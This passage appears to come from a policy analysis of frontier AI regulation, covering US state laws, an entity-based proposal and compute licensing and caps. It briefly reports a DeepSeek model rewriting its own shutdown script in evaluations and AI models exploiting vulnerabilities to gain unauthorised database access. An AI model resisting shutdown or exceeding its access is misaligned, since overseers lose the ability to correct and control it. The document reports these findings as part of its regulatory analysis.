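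The rule has not stopped open releases. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account added that AI companies could do business "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

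DeepSeek has since set stricter conditions for itself. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that, under a policy the company published on 3 December, a model approved for its hosted service needs separate approval before the weights are released. DeepSeek will assess marginal risk by comparing each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. In a recent evaluation by Concordia AI, one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. The filters can be off on a downloaded copy, so the result supports treating the two decisions separately. However, DeepSeek grants the approval itself and can change the policy.

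## Regulating large developers: the entity-based proposal and the California, New York and Illinois laws

The European Union determines which duties apply to Larkfield, the imaginary university lab, by measuring one of its models. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposed measuring the developer instead. Under their plan, published in July 2025, a developer would take on duties once it spent enough on advanced AI research, whatever models it trained. That September, California enacted SB 53, which combines a test of training compute with a test of the developer's revenue, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three laws require developers to publish and file documents, but none is a licensing law, because no official can refuse a developer permission to train or release a model.

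### The case for measuring the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on developing general-purpose AI meant to match or exceed typical human thinking. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on computing alone. They argue that officials can keep track of who meets such a test because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. They are wary of a test based directly on dangerous abilities, because developers would have a reason not to look for abilities that would bring them under regulation.

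An entity-based rule also avoids the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in models it was training, storing or offering. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial marginal risk of severe harm. Publishing a powerful model's weights could well be such a decision.

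Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates many financial firms as entities, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. It regulates medicines individually, because a drug rarely becomes riskier because of anything its maker does after shipping it. A company that hosts a model resembles a bank, since it can change the model or its filters every day. Published weights are more like a drug, so much of the case for continuous supervision does not apply to them. That case still applies to the decision to publish and to everything the developer keeps on its own machines.

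The test for who is regulated does not determine how strict the rules are, so a government could use a spending test to decide who needs a frontier licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible regulation, from disclosure requirements to oversight like that of nuclear power plants, which need operating licences and face continuous inspection. They say only that some transparency rules seem warranted.

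### Who would have duties under a spending test

Larkfield would have none, no matter how strong a model it trained and published. At $40 million a year, it would take 25 years to spend $1 billion.

The sample clause has no research exemption, so a university that spent enough would have the same duties as a company, but only spending on advanced general-purpose AI counts. Some American universities spend more than $1 billion a year on research, but little of that goes to training such models.

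For a large company, the rule applies even to minor releases. Suppose a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI publishes a small translation model for phones. The rule imposes duties on that company but not on Larkfield, whose model is far more capable. The burden depends on what those duties are. If the company only has to report new abilities periodically, it may have nothing to report for the translation model. If it has to complete a full risk assessment for every release, it might stop publishing small models, many of which academics use.

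A spending test works well for regulating a rich laboratory that has no customers yet. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors and spent $1.2 billion on research in its first year would have duties from the start. Under a revenue test it would count as a small business, because money from investors is not revenue.

The spending test works badly for a dangerous model that is cheap to make. A small company could spend $5 million training a downloaded model on private virology data and publish the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the test could miss such cases if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about spending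 heavily to protect critical infrastructure from misuse.

Open weights make this gap more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open models less than a year behind closed ones, so an ability that only the richest companies have today could soon be within reach of developers below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks. That is a good reason to regulate those developers, but a government worried about what anyone can download would also need a rule based on the model.

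They consider deliberate evasion a smaller problem. A company might split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected firms as one. With so few firms at the frontier, the split would also be easy to notice. A harder case would be a company that gave money or computing time to an independent foundation, which then trained and published a model. If the company did not control the foundation, the usual tests for connected firms would not combine their spending.

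### Ball's draft statute

Ball (2025) turned the idea into a draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Ball opens it by stating that ordinary liability law suits fast-changing AI better than fixed regulation or licensing. A developer would have to publish a safety and security framework once it and its affiliates had spent $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 36 months. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of the amount in the earlier sample clause.

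The framework would set out which abilities the developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it uses and when it would stop training or release. The developer could leave out models that cannot pose a serious catastrophic risk, provided it explained why, so the translation model would need only a short explanation. Several requirements take account of what the developer still controls. For example, it would have to describe how it protects unreleased weights and whether it can shut down the copies it hosts.

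The draft lists open-weight release as one of four "distribution modes". The others are hosted access, distribution on users' devices, and open-source release, which requires publishing the code and training data as well as the weights. DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight release by this definition because the company did not publish the training data. The draft places no extra duties on open-weight or open-source releases.

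How a developer distributes its model would matter mainly in court. A court hearing a lawsuit over harm involving an AI model should consider how the developer distributed it and who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the situation that caused the harm. If criminals used a downloaded copy of Larkfield's model to attack hospitals, Larkfield could point out that it had no such ability. But the draft does not make this a defence, and a court could still find the lab careless. That is better for Larkfield than the Center for AI Policy's draft, under which it could have owed the full cost of the attack however careful it had been.

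Under Ball's draft, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. The draft sets no minimum amount of compute or money for this, whereas SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for modifications that cost less than $10 million. Becoming a developer this way usually brings no new paperwork, because a fine-tuner has to publish a framework only if it meets the spending test. Someone who strips a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars would therefore be the legal developer of the modified version but have no duty to assess its risks. The original company would still have to consider misuse and the evasion of controls in its framework, but the draft does not expressly require it to test modified versions.

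A separate duty could affect small academic groups. Developers of any size would have to publish a detailed specification of how a language model should behave if it is designed primarily for children. This would cover a university education department that fine-tuned an open model into a reading tutor for eight-year-olds. Other developers whose products minors might use would need a specification only if they had at least 25 million monthly users. The draft counts users who log in to the developer's own system or call its API, but not people who run a downloaded copy. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these duties, and since its powers generally do not extend to genuine nonprofits, the education department might face little risk of a penalty.

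### The three state laws

The state laws cover a developer once it trains a large enough model, and some of the duties then concern the whole organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this kind of mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, as much narrower than SB 1047.

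New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature still had to pass. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier version and takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, neither version is in force, and developers have to prepare for the amended one. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The full text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

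| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
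| Duties of every frontier developer | Short transparency report at release; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | The same report and ban on misleading statements; incident reports within 72 hours | The same report and ban on misleading statements; incident reports within 72 hours; protection for whistleblowers |
| Main extra duties of large developers | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
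| Open weights | Publishing them counts as deployment; no special rule | Same | Same, but sharing a model mainly for research is not deployment |
| University exemption | None | Accredited colleges and universities in New York State, for academic research | None |
| Main civil penalties | Large developers only, up to $1 million per violation | Large developers only, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |

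Every frontier developer must publish a brief transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include this information in the model card it would normally publish. Only large developers must do the more demanding work, such as describing how they assess catastrophic risk and use outside evaluators. In all three states the main penalties also apply only to large developers, so a small developer that did not publish its report would not be fined under these provisions.

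The disclosure statement required in New York and Illinois is the nearest thing to a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file, and can be charged $1,000 for each day it goes without one. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. It is a registration rather than a licence because neither law lets the regulator reject a complete statement on the ground that the model is dangerous.

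Larkfield's present model is outside all three laws, but a successor with ten times the compute would make the lab a frontier developer. Larkfield's own revenue is far below $500 million, but the laws also count the revenue of affiliates, which include anyone who controls the developer. Many large research universities take in more than $500 million a year. If one of them controlled Larkfield, the lab, with a budget of $40 million, could have all the duties of a large AI company. If two universities shared control, it would be less clear whether their revenue counted, because the New York and Illinois laws define an affiliate by "control" without saying what control means.

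The revenue test may also treat nonprofits less favourably than start-ups. American nonprofits normally report donations and grants as revenue. A research institute that received $600 million from a foundation could therefore count as large, while a start-up that sold $3 billion of shares would not. The statutes do not define gross revenue, so a regulator could exclude gifts.

The New York and Illinois laws may not cover public universities. Both define a "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a state university does not count. The Illinois law has no exemption for academics, but it might still exclude the University of Illinois while applying to a private university such as Northwestern.

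The compute threshold is likely to cover more developers over time. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says the 10^26 figure has no strong technical basis. It cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It warns that the laws will impose audits and reporting duties on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. This objection is weaker for small developers, since they don't have to undergo audits or write a safety framework, than for a rich university or an ordinary software company that trains one large but unremarkable model.

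The Center is also concerned about powerful models that stay below the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. New York's 2025 text covered distilled models, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out. A company can therefore keep its largest model private and publish the weights of a distilled version with many of the same abilities, without having to publish a transparency report for the distilled version.

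### What the laws require when a developer publishes weights

All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Uploading weights clearly qualifies, so the transparency report is due by the time of the upload. The laws do not require the developer to be able to shut the model down, trace copies or monitor users, and the duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased ones. They avoid most of the conditions that made early versions of SB 1047 and the Center for AI Policy's draft difficult for open developers.

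A large developer still has to assess catastrophic risk under its own framework before it publishes. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The laws exclude risk from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". If instructions for making a toxin are already available from other open models but not from any website or textbook, the developer of a new model that provides them cannot use the exclusion. This rule is stricter than SB 1047, which ruled out only comparisons with other covered models, and stricter still than NTIA's test of marginal risk.

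Incident reporting fits published weights less well. A developer must report, for example, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that result in death or injury. The terms of a published model authorise most changes to it. If a criminal fine-tunes the model for weapons work that the terms forbid, the change is arguably unauthorised, but the laws do not settle this. The laws also require reports of harm from catastrophic risks, which can come from an open model as easily as from a hosted one. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, so Larkfield would not break the rule by failing to detect misuse on other people's machines. Members of the public can also file reports.

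A developer that releases open weights also has less control over which states' laws apply to it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the laws cover any developer whose frontier models are accessible to users in the three states. New York's law expressly applies to models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. A company with a hosted service could block customers in New York, but a developer in France or China that posts weights cannot stop people there from running them.

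The definition of deployment also affects academics who study other people's models. Illinois excludes sharing a model mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it, while California and New York exclude sharing only for development or evaluation. A company that gives a university the weights of an unreleased model for research would not owe a transparency report in Illinois. In the other two states, it would have to argue that the university's work counts as evaluation. Testing the model for dangerous abilities would surely qualify, but a purely theoretical study of how it represents grammar internally might not.

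### New York's exemption for universities

RAISE does not apply to "accredited colleges and universities in New York State", to the extent that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. The act does not define academic research, but training a model to study it and publishing the findings should qualify, and selling access through an API should not. Publishing the weights is harder to classify. A university can argue that sharing materials is a normal part of research, but its case would be weaker if it advertised the model to businesses or if a company had paid for the training in return for early access. Because the exemption applies only "to the extent" of the research, a university could be exempt when it trains a model but not when it sells it.

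The location requirement leads to odd results. Columbia University could publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations as part of its research and have no obligations under the Act. On a literal reading, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would need a transparency report for the same model if anyone ran it in New York. MultiState suggests that limiting the Act to models with a link to the state could help protect it from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine restricting state laws that burden or discriminate against interstate trade. Exempting only universities in New York might invite such a challenge.

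The exemption benefits rich universities most. Without it, a small college that exceeded the compute threshold would have only the basic duties and would face none of the main penalties. A private university with revenue in the billions would be a large frontier developer, which must write a safety framework, regularly file summaries of risks from internal use and face possible fines. California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out, so a university such as Stanford would have these duties if it exceeded the threshold.

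New York's 2025 version of the Act covered what happens when a university transfers a model to someone else. The National Law Review described its exemption for universities as conditional. Under its transfer clause, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a model took over the developer's duties if the seller kept none of those rights. The amended Act has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so a company that buys a finished model from Columbia and sells it unchanged does not meet the definition.

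The university might still have duties, because selling a model is hard to describe as academic research. It would then have to produce a transparency report for the sale, and if its revenue exceeded $500 million it would also have to summarise its risk assessments. The company that then offered the model to millions of people would have no duties under the Act unless it trained the model further. Open weights can produce the same result without a sale. If Columbia publishes the weights as research, a company can download them and offer them through a paid service, and it has no duties as long as it leaves them unchanged. The 2025 clause would not have helped here either, because a university that publishes under an open licence keeps its own rights.

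Independent nonprofits, such as research institutes and volunteer groups, get no exemption because they are not accredited colleges, even if they do the same work. Larkfield would also have difficulty qualifying because it is a separate organisation, although two universities run it. The Act fully exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that operates a shared computing centre, and does not limit that exemption to academic research. But the text names the consortium and a related institute, not the centre's users, so Larkfield would probably still be the developer if it trained its next model there as an outside user.

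### Does fine-tuning a frontier model make someone a frontier developer?

SB 53 counts the compute from a model's original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. None of the three laws specifies whether the developer must have trained the preceding model. A group that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it therefore has to decide whether the original developer's compute counts towards its own total.

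On a broad reading, the computing used for the original training run counts towards a modified model's total, because the law refers to "a" preceding model without requiring that it be the developer's own. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model would then also be a frontier model, and the modifier, having trained it, would be a frontier developer. ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* summarises the calculation as all the computing used for initial training and later changes, without limiting it to one organisation. That is consistent with the broad reading, but the firm did not discuss people who modify someone else's model. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis likewise includes pretraining, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the figure.

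On a narrow reading, only the modifier's own compute counts. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Larkfield, after adding 10^22 operations to a downloaded model, has used a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The rule about later changes would then have the more limited purpose of preventing a company from avoiding the law by treating stages of its own training as separate projects. For example, if a company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning the next year, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

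The choice has large consequences for some modifiers. Suppose someone has published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Who trains it further | Operations added | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, without large affiliates | 10^22 | No duties | Basic duties |
| A bank with revenue of $2 billion | 10^21 | No duties | All the duties of a large developer |
| A software company with revenue of $2 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | All the duties of a large developer | All the duties of a large developer |

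Under the broad reading, the bank would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk because it had adapted a public model to read loan documents. It could avoid this requirement by using the model unchanged, although that might be no safer. The Carnegie Endowment describes the purpose of SB 53 as covering the largest developers and sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. The bank is a large business but not a large AI developer in the ordinary sense, so applying the requirement to it is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

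The legislature's findings, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give some further support to the narrow reading. The legislature stated that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. Lawmakers would have had less reason to write this if they thought they had already covered every small group that fine-tunes a frontier model. This evidence is not conclusive, since a fine-tuned frontier model need not be behind the frontier.

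The narrow reading leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the resulting model has used more than 10^26 operations, but neither company has used that many. No one would owe a transparency report for it. The European Union's one-third test would not make the second company a provider either, because it added less than a quarter of the original compute. Under EU rules, however, the first company would already have duties because its model is above 10^25 operations.

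The narrow reading is more convincing for California and New York because their definitions include the words "has used, or intends to use". Illinois's definition omits those words and refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which still suggests the person's own training but is easier to read broadly. The disagreement matters little in practice to a small lab, which could comply under either reading by putting the seven items of the transparency report in its model card. A large company that fine-tunes open models for its customers has more reason to ask for guidance, which New York's regulator could provide because it has the power to make rules.

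### The laws in practice

Only California's law has been operating long enough to observe, and for less than a year. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into effect, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's law as a way of producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own methods of managing risk, and government bodies check the disclosures. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, how to sort incident reports by urgency and which companies the law should cover. For open developers, the question of coverage includes whether the law applies to modifiers and affiliates, which is unresolved.

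Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California also needs more organisations able to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. They report that AI models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Since a developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies, an absence of incident reports would be weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one.

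*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute study of the three laws, supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point. Bailey argues that AI changes too quickly for rules that prescribe particular measures. New York's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all gave consistent and sufficient information. The laws require large developers to publish these frameworks, and a developer can be fined for not following its own.

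The laws give an open developer considerable freedom to write its own conditions for release. They require it to describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, but set no level of risk at which it must keep the weights private. A company could commit to testing deliberately modified versions of its model before it publishes the weights, or it could commit to much less. From 2028, Illinois will have independent auditors check mainly whether a company did what the law and its own framework require, so a company with a modest framework could pass.

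Because the three laws are similar, developers that operate nationally can comply more cheaply, but the wording still differs slightly, as in Illinois's broader research exclusion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that even seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation. A university that publishes one model for the whole country must meet the strictest version of each rule that applies to it, unless Congress replaces the state laws with a federal one.

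## Licensing and capping training runs by compute

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers must publish documents. Compute-based licensing uses the same kind of threshold to decide whether a training run may start. Above it, a university needs permission just as a company does, whether it plans to sell, publish or delete the model. A cap prohibits all runs above a certain size. The most detailed plans come from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit with the same aim.

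### ControlAI's three licences

Andrea Miotti, who later founded ControlAI, first proposed a cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which called on countries to ban AI development above an agreed amount of compute. Under ControlAI's later three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path*, national laws would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rival countries from undoing those laws, and finally scientists would work on powerful AI that people can control.

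ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, gives the thresholds for the national stage. It would turn the government's AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator that issues three licences:

- A training licence for models that use more than 10^25 operations. Applicants must explain how they will manage the risks, including how they would shut the model down.
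- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 operations per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. They must declare the purpose and the sector. Approval is automatic if the application closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability.

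Larkfield, the imaginary university lab, would need a training licence for its model of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. As with the EU's threshold, it could avoid exceeding the limit by stopping training early. The compute licence could affect universities sooner. About 101 Nvidia H100 chips have a combined peak speed of 10^17 operations per second, so a fairly modest university data centre could exceed the compute licence's limit. Even at full speed, those chips would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the university might need a compute licence for a machine too slow to be a practical way of training a model that requires a training licence.

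The brief has no exemption for academics, although it proposes that experts from leading universities advise the regulator. It suggests funding the regulator through fees from those it regulates and mentions no waiver, whereas the Center for AI Policy's draft waived the application fee for research.

ControlAI would also prohibit certain kinds of AI regardless of how much compute they used, including systems that surpass human intelligence in general, systems that escape their designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. The last prohibition could disrupt ordinary academic work, because researchers often use one model to write training text for another or to grade its answers. *A Narrow Path* limits the prohibition to "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation instead of human-written code. A commenter on the plan's announcement pointed out that this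 still seems to include ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. A small experiment in which one model trains another might therefore be illegal, while a run of 9 × 10^24 operations would need no training licence.

### The draft international agreement

MIRI's researchers do not think licensing is enough, because no regulator knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Its draft treaty sets much lower compute thresholds than ControlAI's brief.

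| | ControlAI's US brief | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Licence above 10^25 operations | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | Application licence, with automatic approval for minor changes | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^23 |
| Hardware | Licence above 10^17 operations per second | Monitored facilities for anything above 16 H100 chips or their equivalent |
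| Publishing weights | No specific rule | No rule for permitted models |
| Academics | No exemption | No exemption for institutions, but possible exceptions for safe activities |

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer must hand over all its training code, give supervised access to all its data, and estimate the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

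Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At the prices in the SB 1047 example, a run of 10^22 operations costs $7,500, less than many laboratory instruments. A doctoral student could therefore need the consent of two governments for an experiment of that size.

Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would have prohibited both. Larkfield's model exceeds the cap by a factor of 12. The Center for AI Policy's draft imposed no duties on a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, but the agreement would require the inspectors to approve it.

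The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. An exception could allow a training run above 10^24 operations under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller run. A university hospital could ask for an exception to train a medical model. A linguistics department that wanted to train a general-purpose language model of the same size would have a weaker case, even if the model were only for research.

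### What happens to the weights

Both plans apply their main controls before there is a model to publish. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

A lab may therefore publish an approved model unless a separate condition forbids it. If Larkfield trained a model with 9 × 10^23 operations and the inspectors approved the run, the draft agreement would let the lab post the weights. The technical body could test the finished model, but the stated purpose of these tests is to decide whether to change the thresholds, and the draft gives the body no express power to block a release. This omission is reasonable if every model below the cap is safe to publish, but serious if a permitted model turns out to be unexpectedly good at, say, designing pathogens.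 The authors also recommend that the United States work with China now on standards for open weights and biological or similar risks, which suggests that they do not consider the cap sufficient on its own.

The missing rule matters more in ControlAI's plan, because a licensed model can far exceed the threshold. The plan's regulator could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, and applicants for a training licence must have a shutdown procedure. The regulator would have to decide whether a procedure that covers only the developer's own copies is enough. If not, the training licence would in effect prohibit open release.

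If the regulator allowed publication, people who built applications on Larkfield's model would need their own licences. Automatic approval would make this similar to registration for many of them, but they would still have to declare what they were doing, which developers who use open models don't normally have to do. It is less clear whether a scientist who only examines the weights would count as building an application.

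A separate licence for release would address these problems more directly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* distinguishes between licensing the creation of frontier systems and licensing their dissemination, and *Beyond the Binary* also treats release as a separate decision. The regulator could then judge the finished model instead of predicting its abilities from a training plan.

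Neither plan's training rule covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using the ones with public weights. A company could apparently also publish an older model it had kept private, because publication involves no new training.

The draft agreement instead limits how far people can modify existing models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, so training all of them takes about 2.43 × 10^12 operations per token. The number of tokens that someone could use without approval is

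10^22 ÷ (2.43 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 billion.

The limit with approval is about 41 billion. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less training than that, so the limit would mainly stop people from making old models much more capable.

The draft also does not specify whether compute is counted cumulatively across successive runs. Five runs of 9 × 10^21 operations would each fall below the approval threshold, but together they would use 4.5 × 10^22. An inspector could treat them as one process, and the draft restricts research into training methods designed to evade the limits. An explicit rule for adding up runs would still be clearer.

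### Better algorithms and distillation

A fixed compute threshold corresponds to more capable models over time, because developers learn to get more from the same compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, if a model needs C operations today, an equally capable one will need about C ÷ 3^t after t years.

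| Years from now | To match a model that takes 10^25 today | To match a model that takes 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After two years, Larkfield could match its present model with 1.3 × 10^24 operations and would no longer need ControlAI's training licence. After four years, the cluster of 16 H100s could produce in nine days what would take it two years today. Progress is also uneven. The transformer design behind modern language models cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. One commenter on *A Narrow Path* called algorithmic progress the plan's main weakness, since regulators who watch large data centres cannot easily stop it.

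Regulators could lower the threshold as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Under the draft agreement, the technical body's director could do this immediately in urgent cases, but the change would last beyond 30 days only if the United States and China both agreed. An ordinary American agency would take longer. Mark and Scher describe two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, which could total 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule. At the estimated rate of progress, the compute needed for a given capability would halve in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps.

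Each reduction would also subject more university labs to the rules. The largest companies exceed all of these thresholds, so a lower one mainly adds developers with smaller budgets. Some academic models, such as the Swiss Apertus, already exceed the draft agreement's cap. If the coalition lowered the cap in line with the table, within about four years the cap would prohibit training runs that a single university department could complete in two weeks.

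*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute only as a filter for further scrutiny. A university above the line might then have to report its plans and show that its model is harmless, which is a lighter burden than a ban. Another option is a much higher cap. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives 10^27 operations as an example, a thousand times MIRI's figure. That cap would hardly affect universities for years, but it would permit many models that MIRI considers too dangerous to train.

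Distillation could also let a company stay below ControlAI's threshold. For example, a company might train a small "student" model with 2 × 10^24 operations on text from a larger "teacher" that took 5 × 10^25 to train. If the regulator counts only the student's training, the company can stay below the threshold while reproducing many of the teacher's abilities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) therefore recommends counting all the compute a developer uses to develop the final system. *Keep the Future Human* also counts earlier computation, including preparing data.

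This works when the same company trains both models. It is harder to apply when a university distils a model it downloaded. If the original training counts, a student project that uses the outputs of Llama 3.1 starts with a total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations and needs a licence before doing any training of its own. If it doesn't count, anyone can use published weights to get around the threshold. The draft agreement defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to exclude generating text with a teacher model. Inspectors could keep distillation off the approved list for larger runs, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 operations.

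### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues want to stop the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered machines, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that the government monitors it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

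The draft agreement's restrictions on research could matter more to universities than its compute cap. The draft forbids governments to assist prohibited research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" and other means, and requires them to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. A professor could break the resulting national law by supervising a thesis on more efficient training, even if the student used one desktop computer. Inspectors might interview researchers in neighbouring fields and keep track of where they work. The paper estimates that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, compared with roughly 5,000 researchers at top AI companies.

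Unlike the compute cap, the research rule would also limit what developers can publish about their methods. Larkfield might be free to publish the weights of a small model but not the code and paper that explain a new method for training it. Academic groups that publish everything would therefore lose more than a company that releases only weights. The rule could also restrict pooling computers over the internet, which is how volunteer groups train models.

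The paper says that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here. It argues that if algorithms kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. This argument is sound if the aim is to hold AI capabilities at a fixed level for decades. A government that only wants to delay the most advanced models by a few years could accept that a compute cap will become somewhat less effective and leave academic research unrestricted.

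### What the US Constitution would allow

Aaron Scher also co-wrote the 2025 legal paper with Alex Mark, so its doubts about research restrictions do not come from an opponent. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect commercial AI research as it does academic work, though perhaps less strongly, and they say it does not protect hardware at all. A limit on chips or operations is therefore easier to defend than a ban on publishing an algorithm.

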